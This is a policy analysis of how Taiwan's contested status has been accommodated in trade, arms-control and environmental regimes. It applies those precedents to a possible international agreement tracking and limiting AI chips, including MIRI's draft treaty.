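Beijing has thus accepted Taiwanese officials in a non-binding forum on chips. This makes a similar forum on AI chips fairly plausible, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would accept them in an agreement with inspections and penalties.

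### Binding rules in the Information Technology Agreement

The WTO's Information Technology Agreement binds both China and Taiwan. Its members abolish their tariffs on chips, computers and other technology products. The agreement dates from December 1996 and was open to states and separate customs territories still applying to the WTO, so Taiwan could join early. Wu pointed out at the June 2001 meeting in California that Taiwan was already a member, although it did not enter the WTO until January 2002. China joined the agreement in 2003.

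Each participant writes the tariff cuts into its own list of WTO commitments, so the agreement does not require Beijing to recognize any particular status for Taipei. Other members can challenge a broken commitment through the WTO's dispute procedure. In July 2015 the participants negotiated an expansion to cover newer products, including some complex chips, and all six members of the semiconductor forum later implemented it.

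These tariff commitments are the clearest evidence that Beijing can accept the same binding obligations on chips as Taipei. But tariffs are unusually easy to check, because they are published and importers who are overcharged will complain. Nobody has to send inspectors to Taiwan or settle who has authority there.

### Tracking diamonds through the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process for rough diamonds is the closest precedent for tracking a good from producer to buyer. Governments launched it in 2003 to stop rebel groups from funding wars by selling diamonds into the legal trade. Each shipment that crosses a border must travel in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate from the exporting government. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

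The ban on trade with non-participants created a problem over Taiwan. The scheme's founding document defines a participant as a state or a regional economic organization such as the EU. China, a participant from the start, would not have accepted Taiwan as a state. But if Taiwan had stayed entirely outside, participants would have had to stop trading rough diamonds with its dealers.

The scheme solved this by adding a note to its list of participants, recording that the "rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" has met the minimum requirements. Like "fishing entity", the phrase describes an activity without specifying what kind of government regulates it. This lets participants trade with Taiwan without counting it as a participant.

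Taiwan's trade authorities issue the certificates for its exports, so China belongs to a control scheme in which other governments rely on documents from a government office in Taipei. For anyone designing a chip registry, this is perhaps the most encouraging detail. The scheme's rules require every certificate number to include the two-letter ISO 3166 country code, which is TW for Taiwan. The EU's list of approved authorities uses Taiwan's long WTO name instead.

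Taiwan has much less say in how the scheme works. The participants decide by consensus, and Taiwan is not one of them, so it can't block a decision. Its attendance is also insecure. In May 2017 Australia, which chaired the scheme that year, invited a Taiwanese delegation to a meeting in Perth. According to Australian press reports at the time, Chinese delegates protested by shouting during an Aboriginal elder's welcome at the opening ceremony, and the Taiwanese had to leave. Taiwan also lost its place at the World Health Assembly that month, a year after the DPP took office in Taipei.

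The protest did not end Taiwan's certificates. Beijing objected to Taiwanese officials attending but left the technical arrangement in place, much as it has continued to approve some experts for the WHO's technical meetings. This works for the diamond trade because Taiwan handles few rough diamonds and the rules rarely depend on its advice. A similar agreement on AI chips would have to regulate Taiwan, the largest producer, without giving it a say in the rules.

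### Bodies that Beijing stays out of

Some organizations include Taiwan but not mainland China. One is the Egmont Group, which connects financial intelligence units, the agencies that collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Another is the International Competition Network, where Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission and other competition authorities compare how they handle mergers and cartels.

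Beijing has not officially cited Taiwan as the reason for its absence from either body, but commentators often assume that it is. That explanation fits Beijing's published rules, since Taiwan sends a government agency to both bodies and joined them before Beijing could set terms.

Beijing may have other reasons for staying out of these bodies. The Egmont Group expects its members to be operationally independent and to share financial intelligence with foreign agencies, and Beijing may prefer to choose its partners through bilateral agreements. It can also consult foreign competition authorities without joining a network whose recommendations are not binding. Macau's financial intelligence unit joined the Egmont Group in 2009, ten years after Macau returned to Chinese rule, so Beijing evidently did not object to every Chinese agency belonging to the same body as a Taiwanese one.

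China takes part in semiconductor forums alongside Taiwan, so Taiwan's presence alone does not keep Beijing out, at least when Chinese companies have something to gain and Beijing accepts the name Taiwan uses. Beijing loses fairly little by staying out of the Egmont Group or the competition network, and both can function without it. An agreement to limit advanced AI chips would be much less useful without China, so Beijing would have more leverage if it threatened to stay away.

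## Control treaties that leave Taiwan outside

Some treaties restrict trade with countries that have not joined, which gives governments a reason to join and keeps producers from escaping the rules by moving abroad. Taiwan can't join, because these treaties admit only states and Beijing already represents China in them. The Kimberley Process got around this with a note about Taiwan's diamond-trading entity. Governments found no similar workaround for the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

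### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and controls the chemicals used to make them. It took effect on 29 April 1997, four days after Beijing ratified it. Members declare their relevant plants and trade to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors. China had received 710 inspections by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

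The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules for trade with non-parties:

| Schedule | What it covers | Trade with non-parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | Weapons such as sarin, and ingredients with little or no civilian use | None |
| **2** | Riskier ingredients with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol (mustard gas, but also inks) | None in either direction since April 2000 |
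| **3** | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene (a First World War gas, but also plastics) | Exports need an end-use certificate |

An end-use certificate is the importing government's written assurance that the buyer will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. American exporters have to follow the rules in *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, issued by BIS, the US export control agency. For a Schedule 3 shipment to Taiwan, the certificate has to come from the authorities in Taipei, whether or not the exporter's government recognizes them.

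Taiwan had a lot of trade at stake. *禁止化學武器公約之研究*, a master's thesis by 張謨猷 (2004), ranks it among the world's top eleven chemical producers. Taipei set up its own trade controls and sent officials abroad to study how members ran theirs. *赴美加考察CWC列管丙類化學物質貿易管理制度報告*, by the trade official 陳 (2001), describes a visit to the United States and Canada that autumn to study Schedule 3 controls, after two earlier study trips to the United States and Europe. The timing was probably deliberate, because the convention required its members to consider, five years after it took effect, whether to further restrict Schedule 3 trade with non-members, and that date was only months away. The members left the certificate system in place.

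The ban on Schedule 2 trade turned out to help Beijing. A leaked American cable, WikiLeaks (2007), cites Taiwanese customs statistics showing that China had become Taiwan's only foreign supplier of Schedule 2 chemicals. Taiwan's factories used them to make specialty glass and light-emitting diodes, to clean semiconductors, and to add trace elements that change how semiconductors conduct. Suppliers in other member countries had presumably stopped because of the ban. Beijing held that the ban did not apply to its own shipments because they were "internal transfers", not "exports".

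Beijing's reading fits the rules if one accepts that Taiwan is part of China. A WTO chapter on the convention quotes a definition of "export" as movement from territory under one member's jurisdiction or control into that of "another State". But if Taiwan belongs to a member state, other countries may sell to it too, and a Japanese company may ship Schedule 2 chemicals there as freely as to Shanghai. Other governments seem to have treated Taiwan as outside the convention, which left Chinese suppliers without foreign competitors.

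Including Taiwan in the system would have required getting its declarations to the OPCW and OPCW inspectors into its plants. According to the cable, Beijing insisted that Taipei first accept the one-China principle and blocked efforts to find a formula both sides could accept. The American diplomats thought Beijing benefited from the situation and had no incentive to change it.

Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong suggests how it would have preferred Taiwan to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hong Kong has had its own law on the convention since 2004 and sends its declarations to the OPCW through the central government. Beijing arranged something similar for Taiwan under WHO's health regulations, but Taipei would hardly have agreed to it for its chemical industry.

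China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised to "actively seek a proper solution" for the "Taiwan Region" under the one-China principle, but did not say what the solution would be. The promise was on an older version of its web page, with figures up to June 2011. In August 2025 the page no longer included it. The section's heading still mentioned Taiwan, but the text covered only Hong Kong and Macao.

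The DPP's refusal to accept the one-China principle may explain the deadlock up to 2008, but not the next eight years, when the KMT governed. The American diplomats' explanation fits that period better. Beijing gave up little by letting Taiwan observe a health meeting, whereas an arrangement on chemicals would have exposed Chinese suppliers to competition and given Taipei a direct relationship with an arms control body. This is partly guesswork, since the cable describes the trade only up to 2007.

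### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and to clean electronics. Article 4, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), made members ban imports of these substances from "any State not party" within a year. An amendment extended the ban to exports, starting in 1993.

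Paragraph 8 of the article makes an exception that lets members trade with a non-party state if a meeting of the parties determines that the state fully complies with the protocol's controls and the state has submitted data to show it. For Taiwan, this meant asking for a decision from a meeting that Beijing attended, under a clause about states.

British diplomats tried to get around this. Britain had a commercial interest in the outcome because Hong Kong, then a British colony, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production plants there. At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, British diplomats sounded out European and other governments about two possible solutions, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The parties could formally decide to apply the protocol to Taiwan or reach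 an understanding about Article 4 outside the meeting, neither of which would require anyone to recognize Taiwan as a state.

The effort then failed because of a public statement from the Taiwanese side. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records what appears to be the whole exchange, without naming Taiwan, China or either speaker. An observer for a non-governmental organization reported a 30 percent cut in CFCs "in one area of one country" and asked for its data to be recorded and sent to the parties. The representative of "one country" objected that the area was a province, and that the protocol already bound it because the country was a party. He said he could not accept direct relations between a province and the protocol's secretariat, and that the province should send its figures to the national government, which would add them to the country's total.

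The speaker was probably from the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which was among the observers at the meeting. The institute, a laboratory backed by Taiwan's government, had helped found TSMC five years earlier. The British concluded that the statement had ended any hope of persuading all the parties, including Beijing, for the foreseeable future. Taipei had only reported good news, but this made Beijing respond in public to something diplomats were trying to settle quietly.

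The parties didn't need Beijing's agreement, since their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. *Montreal Protocol* (Hogwood, 1993), a British minute, explains why nobody wanted a vote. Sue Hogwood, an official in the foreign ministry's environment department, wrote that colleagues regarded China's participation as "the jewel in the crown". Governments would avoid anything that risked its withdrawal, and several European ones wanted any action to be acceptable to Beijing. The British papers don't describe any threat by Beijing to leave, so its ability to do so was apparently enough to deter a vote.

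Britain therefore turned to an interpretation that the US State Department favoured. Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party", and Britain did not recognise Taiwan as a state, so on this reading the ban did not apply to it. Trade with Taiwan could continue because of the same non-recognition that usually excludes it from international regimes.

The British legal adviser Jill Barrett called the reading legitimate but "rather literal", because it did not fully fit the treaty's environmental purpose (Barrett (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*). Some colleagues wanted to tell Taipei that the exemption depended on its good behaviour. Barrett replied that a government would lose credibility if it changed a public legal position for obviously non-legal reasons. Once Britain adopted the reading, it would lose whatever leverage the protocol gave it over Taiwan's CFC production.

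Ian Fletcher, a trade official, was more worried about a ban on Taiwan's trade. In the Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993), he argued that the literal reading was the only realistic choice. Taiwan was applying to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Fletcher warned that if Taiwan joined and also followed the ozone rules, a ban would probably break GATT's rules against discrimination.

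Barrett asked how Britain could then put pressure on Taiwan if it ignored the ozone rules. Fletcher suggested using GATT's exception for measures that protect life or health, but conceded that this would be unilateral action outside the protocol. That largely confirms Barrett's point. Governments could still have restricted trade with Taiwan, but each would have had to choose to do so and defend the decision on its own.

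The European Community's regulation was an obstacle because it banned trade with "non-Parties", a term that could include Taiwan. UKRep Brussels' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) reports that the European Commission, which companies had also lobbied, was proposing to change the term to "State not Party". In June, Barrett found the new wording in four of the draft's five trade articles. The fifth, which corresponded to the exception for countries that comply, still used "non-Party".

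The wording of later European law is less favourable to the British reading. The European Union regulation (2009) applies the trade ban both to non-party states and to territories the protocol does not cover. But it lets the Commission lift the ban for a territory whose authorities comply fully with the protocol and have submitted the data it requires. A territory can therefore gain an exemption without a decision by the parties, in which Beijing would have a say.

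The United States seems to have kept to its literal reading of "State not party". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2012) has a list for countries that comply without being parties, and the list is empty. Taiwan does not need to be listed there if it is not a "State not party".

### Nuclear inspection

Taiwan left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1971, but the agency's inspectors still visit its nuclear sites, sometimes unannounced. A three-way agreement with Washington transferred the inspection role from the United States to the agency. *IAEA* (2025), from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, dates the agreement to 1964. The current text, which the agency published in March 1972, still refers to the "Republic of China" (IAEA). In 1998 Taipei accepted the agency's stricter inspection rules through an exchange of letters, earlier than most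 members did. Beijing joined only in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, so the inspections did not need its approval as a member when they began, and they have continued since it joined. The agency treats its relations with Taipei as non-governmental and calls the island "Taiwan, China" in its reports, which probably makes the inspections easier for Beijing to tolerate. Washington's part in the agreement also gives Beijing a reason not to challenge it.

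| | Chemical weapons | Ozone | Nuclear material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who inspects in Taiwan** | Only Taiwan's own authorities | Only Taiwan's own authorities (the protocol has no inspectors) | IAEA inspectors |
| **Who receives the data** | Taipei; the OPCW gets no declarations from it | Taipei; Beijing insisted that figures go through it | The IAEA |
| **What Taiwan is called** | No agreed name; "Taiwan Region" in Beijing's statement | No name in the protocol; an unnamed "province" in the 1992 exchange | "Republic of China" in the agreement, "Taiwan, China" in reports |
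| **Beijing's consent** | Others sought it; Beijing demanded the one-China principle first | Others hoped for it, then chose a reading that did not need it | Not needed at the start, because Beijing was not a member |

The nuclear case is the only one with international inspectors, and its legal basis predates Beijing's membership. A new treaty could not have such a basis if Beijing took part from the beginning. It would be easier to involve a third government, as the nuclear case does.

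### What Taiwan can achieve by complying alone

Taiwan has followed the ozone rules anyway. It phased out CFCs and halons before 2010, and its rules on their replacements, HCFCs, closely match the protocol. Under Taiwan's *HCFCs Consumption Management Regulations* (WTO, 2017), companies may trade HCFCs only with states or regions that comply with the protocol. Taiwan therefore enforces a version of the protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, though it is not a party itself. The 2017 rules required HCFC consumption to end by 2030, and a June 2025 draft would move the deadline up to 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Taiwan Revises HCFCs Management Regulations, Aims for Zero Consumption by 2026*.

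In February 2025 Taipei also restricted 18 hydrofluorocarbons, newer refrigerants that warm the climate. IIR's *Taiwan adopts new regulations on HFCs to comply with the Kigali Amendment* reports that the rules follow a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol and should cut use of these chemicals by more than 80 percent by the late 2040s.

Taiwan's compliance did not require Beijing's permission, and it protects the ozone layer as much as if Taiwan were a party. It also strengthens Taiwan's legal position on trade. Because Taiwan is now in the WTO, Fletcher's warning about discriminating against a compliant Taiwan is stronger than it was in 1993. The argument would be weaker for chips, because governments that restrict them usually cite national security, for which WTO rules have a separate exception.

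Complying with the Montreal Protocol has not given Taiwan any standing in it, and Taiwan has no vote when the parties change the rules it copies. Its notice to the WTO about its import ban, *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (WTO, 2020), cites a Taiwanese regulation with the protocol's name in its title. But the notice justifies the ban as a health and environmental measure under GATT and leaves the field for other treaty commitments blank, presumably because Taipei can't claim to be bound by the protocol.

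Good conduct by Taiwan also does not oblige other governments to trade with it. Taipei had trade controls on chemicals by 2001, but in 2007 it was still buying all its imported Schedule 2 chemicals from China. Governments that wanted to keep trading CFCs with Taiwan found a reading of the Montreal Protocol that allowed it, but they were understandably more cautious about chemicals that can be used to make weapons.

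Taipei already controls chip technology in this way. In November 2025 its economy ministry proposed adding quantum computers and advanced semiconductor equipment to its export control list, to meet what it called its obligations against weapons proliferation (BusinessWorld, *Taiwan to further tighten export controls for dual-use technology*, 2025). Taipei could copy the limits in a compute agreement just as easily, but other governments would have to rely on its own figures unless it agreed to let outsiders check them.

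Any trade ban in such an agreement would need careful wording. If it covered only "states" outside the agreement, most members could keep buying Taiwan's chips but would have no treaty basis for demanding its production figures. If it also covered "territories", members would cut themselves off from the largest producer of advanced chips, unless the agreement let them certify Taiwan's compliance without a vote that Beijing could block.

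## Where Taiwan's status would come up in a compute agreement

Researchers have published several detailed designs for a compute agreement, and most would track AI chips starting at the factory, which is usually in Taiwan. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

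### What the published designs do about Taiwan

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban the largest AI training runs, register every sizeable group of AI chips and monitor the factories that make new ones. A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China.

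The draft's fifteen articles do not mention Taiwan. In their commentary on the third article, Scher and colleagues concede that Taiwan "complicates our agreement concept" and suggest an arrangement modeled on Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan would stay outside the treaty but declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and open its plants to inspectors, perhaps under a three-way agreement that includes the United States.

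The IAEA's nuclear inspections in Taiwan began before Beijing joined the agency. MIRI's draft would make Beijing a founding member with a veto over the technical body's decisions, so it could block an arrangement with Taipei at the start or obstruct it later.

Another problem is that the draft lets only parties own AI chips or chipmaking capacity that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It also sets a presumption against selling chips or chipmaking machines to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". Taken literally, these rules would forbid TSMC to run its most advanced plants and cut it off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines those plants depend on. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they want production to continue under monitoring, but the articles themselves would have to include an exception for Taiwan.

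*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Seven include a registry of where AI chips are, six would track production, and three would send inspectors into chip plants. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty problems.

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss halting production at any plant that can't be tracked, and MIRI's draft contains the same measure. Under this rule, a disagreement between Beijing and Taipei about who could invite the inspectors could stop most of the world's AI chip production. Beijing would probably lose less from such a halt than Washington, because American companies buy far more of Taiwan's AI chips than Chinese companies do, and China has its own chipmakers.

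Other papers work out particular pieces:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each high-performance chip at the point of manufacture. A central database would then record its serial number, owners, declared use and every transfer. For most AI chips, the first entry would come from Taiwan.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers plant inspections in more detail, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. It also describes a shared list of countries to which chip exports would need an international licence. Someone would have to decide whether Taiwan gets its own line on that list.
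- Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, start with chips that have already left the factory. They propose checks on where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. The US export control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry these out, with methods that would take about a year to introduce.

Checks on exported chips avoid much of the dispute over Taiwan, because nobody needs to enter a Taiwanese plant. But these checks would not reveal chips that a factory made without declaring them.

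### The status question in each part

A compute agreement would raise the question of Taiwan's status in at least ten places:

| Part of the agreement | The question it raises |
| --- | --- |
| **Signature** | Can anyone other than a state sign? |
| **Name** | What do the English and Chinese texts call Taipei's officials, and must staff and hosts use the same name? |
| **Territorial clause** | Does Beijing's signature cover Taiwan? |
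| **Country codes in the registry** | Do chips made in Taiwan appear under TW or CN, and with what name beside the code? |
| **Plant inspections** | Who invites the inspectors, approves them and signs their report? |
| **Data and notices of violation** | Do they go to Taipei, to Beijing or to both? |
| **Votes** | Can Taiwan vote or block a consensus, or only speak? |
| **Staff posts** | Can a Taiwanese engineer work for the technical body, and under which nationality? |
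| **Meeting places** | Will every host admit Taipei's officials, and on what papers? |
| **Penalties on non-parties** | Is Taiwan a non-party? |

MIRI's draft limits signature to states in its opening words, "The States concluding this Agreement". Wording such as "governments and separate customs territories" would allow Taipei to take part, as the WTO's rules do.

The territorial clause is harder because omitting it would not settle whether the agreement covers Taiwan. Under ordinary treaty law, a treaty binds each party for its whole territory unless the parties intended otherwise. Beijing could therefore say that it had signed for Taiwan, and other governments could deny it. A clause limited to territory that a party controls would assign the duties to whoever can perform them, but it would make explicit that Beijing does not control Taiwan. An annex listing the monitored plants by company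 and street address might avoid the problem, since it would not have to name a country.

A registry code can also affect how many chips each country may produce. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips. If negotiators divided that limit among countries and the registry put Taiwan's chips under CN, those chips would use up China's share even though most of them go to American companies. Beijing might then have a practical reason to prefer a separate code for Taiwan.

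Taipei perhaps has most to lose from sharing data. The technical body MIRI proposes would have to pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. Even if Taipei reported directly to that body under a name it accepted, TSMC's production records would still reach Beijing, which claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taipei would therefore need limits on what the technical body passes on, as well as a seat.

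The draft lets a party approve the team that inspects its suspected sites. Taiwan, as a non-party, would not have this right unless its separate arrangement provided it, so the team could include officials from Beijing.

Votes matter less under this design than under most, because only Executive Council members would vote on major decisions. Taiwan would have no vote, but neither would Japan or the Netherlands at the start. Staff posts could matter more than usual, because the division that tracks chips would need people who know how TSMC's plants work. If the technical body hired by nationality, it would have to count Taiwanese applicants as Chinese, create a separate category for them or turn them away.

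The question of Taiwan's status is most dangerous in the penalties. MIRI's draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" against anyone, including a non-party, on credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. These can include sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other parties agree not to treat these actions as aggression if they meet the draft's conditions.

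The draft forbids annexation and the use of such actions as a pretext for wider military aims. The Executive Council would review each action, but it decides by consensus, so Beijing could presumably block a finding against itself. Beijing could therefore have a treaty argument for attacking computing facilities in Taiwan, however weak its evidence. Neither Taipei nor Washington could sensibly accept such an article unless it explicitly excluded Taiwan.

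### 10,000 chips from Hsinchu

The following hypothetical example uses the draft's deadlines. Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 AI chips in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and the buyer ships them to a data centre in a third country. Each chip is as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit. By their figures, these chips could reach the draft's limit on training in about 1.2 days.

| Step | Taiwan is a participant | Beijing claims to answer for Taiwan |
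| --- | --- | --- |
| **Declaration** | Taipei notifies the technical body at least 14 days before shipment and attaches TSMC's production record. | Beijing must file the notice but has no access to the record. Taipei refuses to send it through Beijing. |
| **Registry entry** | TSMC's serial numbers go in under TW before the chips leave. The importing government confirms their arrival. | Beijing wants the entry under CN. The first reliable count is the importing government's. |
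| **Inspection** | Inspectors in Hsinchu compare the chips produced with the chips shipped. A second team visits the data centre. | Beijing consents to a factory visit that it can't arrange. Inspectors see only the data centre. |
| **Suspected breach** | The data centre has 9,000 chips. Taipei acknowledges the query within 36 hours and sends packing records within five days. | The query goes to Beijing, which can forward it, ignore it or blame Taipei. |

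If Taiwan participated, the packing records would show whether all 10,000 chips left Hsinchu. If they did, investigators could concentrate on the shipping company and the data centre. If Beijing represented Taiwan instead, nobody could rule out that TSMC had shipped only 9,000 chips, or that someone had diverted the other 1,000 before export. The missing 1,000 chips would take about 12 days to reach the training limit.

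Beijing would also take a risk by answering for Taiwan. If it missed the five-day deadline, it would be in breach over a factory it has never controlled. It could veto any penalty, so the damage would mainly be to its reputation. Other governments could reasonably ask whether Beijing wanted responsibility for TSMC's records or only the right to speak for Taiwan.

The inquiry would become more awkward if a Chinese company were renting the data centre, because Beijing would then be answering for both the exporter and the suspected user. This is a realistic possibility. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

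Even if Taiwan participated, TSMC would worry about exposing its customers' secrets, and Beijing might suspect Taipei of hiding chips for Washington. But inspectors could investigate that suspicion by checking the records in Hsinchu.

### Four legal forms

How many of these questions negotiators would have to settle depends partly on the legal form they chose:

| Form | Who signs | How Taiwan would take part |
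| --- | --- | --- |
| **UN treaty** | States | Through Beijing, or by complying from outside |
| **Agreement among selected governments** | Whoever the founders invite | Under a category written for it, if Beijing agrees or joins later |
| **US–China deal with supplier commitments** | Washington and Beijing | Through TSMC and a separate agreement with Washington |
| **Industry scheme** | Companies | Through TSMC and other Taiwanese companies |

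**A UN treaty** would bring in the most countries but give Taipei the smallest role. The UN Secretariat, which handles treaty signatures, refused Taipei's attempt in 2007 to join the convention on discrimination against women. Taipei later wrote the convention into its own law, much as it had done with the ozone rules, and it could do the same with chip limits.

**An agreement among selected governments** could start with those that control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Its founders could set their own membership rules and even create a category for a single unusual case, as the tuna commission's treaty did with "fishing entity". If Beijing were a founder, however, it could refuse to sign unless it found the category acceptable.

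**A US–China deal** is closest to the diplomacy now under way. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best AI chip China could buy under licence. Another meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami (AsiaOne).

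If Washington and Beijing agreed on chip limits, Washington could promise to provide production figures from Taiwan. American export rules already cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the Commerce Department could make reporting a condition of its licences. Washington could also get the figures through an unofficial agreement with Taipei.

The United States and Taiwan have made such agreements since 1979 through the American Institute in Taiwan and its counterpart, the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). These offices sign in place of the two governments, but both sides treat many of the agreements as binding. A 2013 agreement governs American nuclear exports to Taiwan, so it is a fairly close model for an agreement on controlled chips. Beijing opposed a 2023 trade agreement but could not stop it, and Congress approved it by law.

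Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments also apply to Taiwan. The United States can therefore regulate trade with Taiwan without deciding whether it is a state.

The arrangement would have two main weaknesses. Beijing might not trust the figures it received from its chief rival, although an auditor acceptable to both could help. Taipei would have to carry out terms negotiated without it, as with the 2005 WHO memorandum.

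**An industry scheme** would raise the fewest questions about status, because TSMC can sign a contract without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status. Companies from Taiwan and mainland China already meet in the World Semiconductor Council. But companies can't compel a foreign data centre to admit auditors, and competition law might limit any agreement among them to restrict output. If governments enforced the scheme through export licences, Taipei would again have to act as a government, although only under its own law.

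Of the four, the US–China deal with supplier commitments looks the most workable. It covers the factories without requiring Beijing and Taipei to sign the same document. But it relies heavily on Washington, and if US–China relations broke down, the limits and the inspections would probably both end.

### Taiwan's place in current AI forums

In August 2025, **the UN** set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Beijing's usual rules for UN bodies would deny Taipei an official place in either. A Taiwanese scientist might be able to serve on the panel as an individual, but the UN would presumably list that person as Chinese.

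The **World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization** is an intergovernmental body that China initiated outside the UN, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Cameroon among the founders. Four months before the signing, Cameroon's visa label for Taiwan had kept Taiwan out of the WTO conference.

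UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the launch conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Xinhua's two reports don't mention Taiwan. Beijing founded and hosts the organization, so Taipei could hardly expect better terms there than in the UN. If the organization ran a compute agreement, Taiwan would face its least favourable combination of membership rules and host conditions.

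**The Manchester Compact** is a British proposal for the G20, which includes China but not Taiwan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set it out on 30 November 2026. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these requires counting chips, so the G20 could probably agree on them without discussing Taiwan.

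Britain wants international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). The compact has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions on a tight schedule, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Britain would have little reason to add a dispute over Taiwan unless the compact expanded to cover hardware.

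**Pax Silica** is a US-led group of governments that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, partly in competition with China. Taiwan attended its Washington summit in June 2026 as a non-signatory (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026). The State Department told Taiwan's Central News Agency that Taiwan's advanced manufacturing was central to the AI revolution. A senior American diplomat said advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026). In mid-November, the United States, India and eight other nations signed a further declaration on protecting these supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

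Beijing has no veto in Pax Silica, yet Taiwan, the largest maker of advanced chips, was still not a signatory at the June summit. The members' own one-China policies probably explain this better than direct pressure from Beijing, since many governments will work with Taipei but avoid signing a document beside it. Even an agreement that started without Beijing might therefore give Taiwan less than full membership.

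## Which conditions Beijing would likely hold fixed and which it might trade

Beijing does not seem to have said publicly what terms it would set for Taiwan in an agreement on AI chips. Any forecast is therefore an inference, mostly from earlier cases in which Beijing had to decide how large a role for Taiwan it could tolerate.

### Eight cases compared

| | Non-state name | Status as a state party | Who was in first | Beijing's approval | Limit on rank | Vote for Taiwan |
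| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **APEC** | "Chinese Taipei" | No; members are "economies" | Both joined together | At entry; as host, Beijing added conditions | No president, foreign minister or vice foreign minister | Yes, by consensus |
| **WTO** | Separate customs territory | No | China, by 21 days | At entry | None known | Yes |
| **Asian Development Bank** | "Taipei, China" | Left unstated | Taiwan, by 20 years | For the terms of 1986 | None known; ministers attend | Yes |
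| **Animal health body** | "Chinese Taipei" | No; "non-sovereign regional member" | Taiwan, by 38 years | For the 2007 text, reportedly | None known | Yes |
| **WHO memorandum** | "Taiwan, China" | No; experts attend as individuals | China | For each expert | Below director-general | No |
| **Chip council and officials' meeting** | "Chinese Taipei" | No; neither rests on a treaty | Taiwan, by about seven years | None known | None written | Unclear |
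| **Kimberley Process** | "Rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" | No; not even a participant | China | Implied, since participants decide by consensus | None known | No |
| **Chemical weapons treaty** | None agreed | No; only states can join | China | Withheld | Does not apply | No |

None of the eight regimes gives Taiwan a name or legal status that implies it is a state. The nuclear inspection agreement still calls it the "Republic of China", but that text was written twelve years before Beijing joined the agency.

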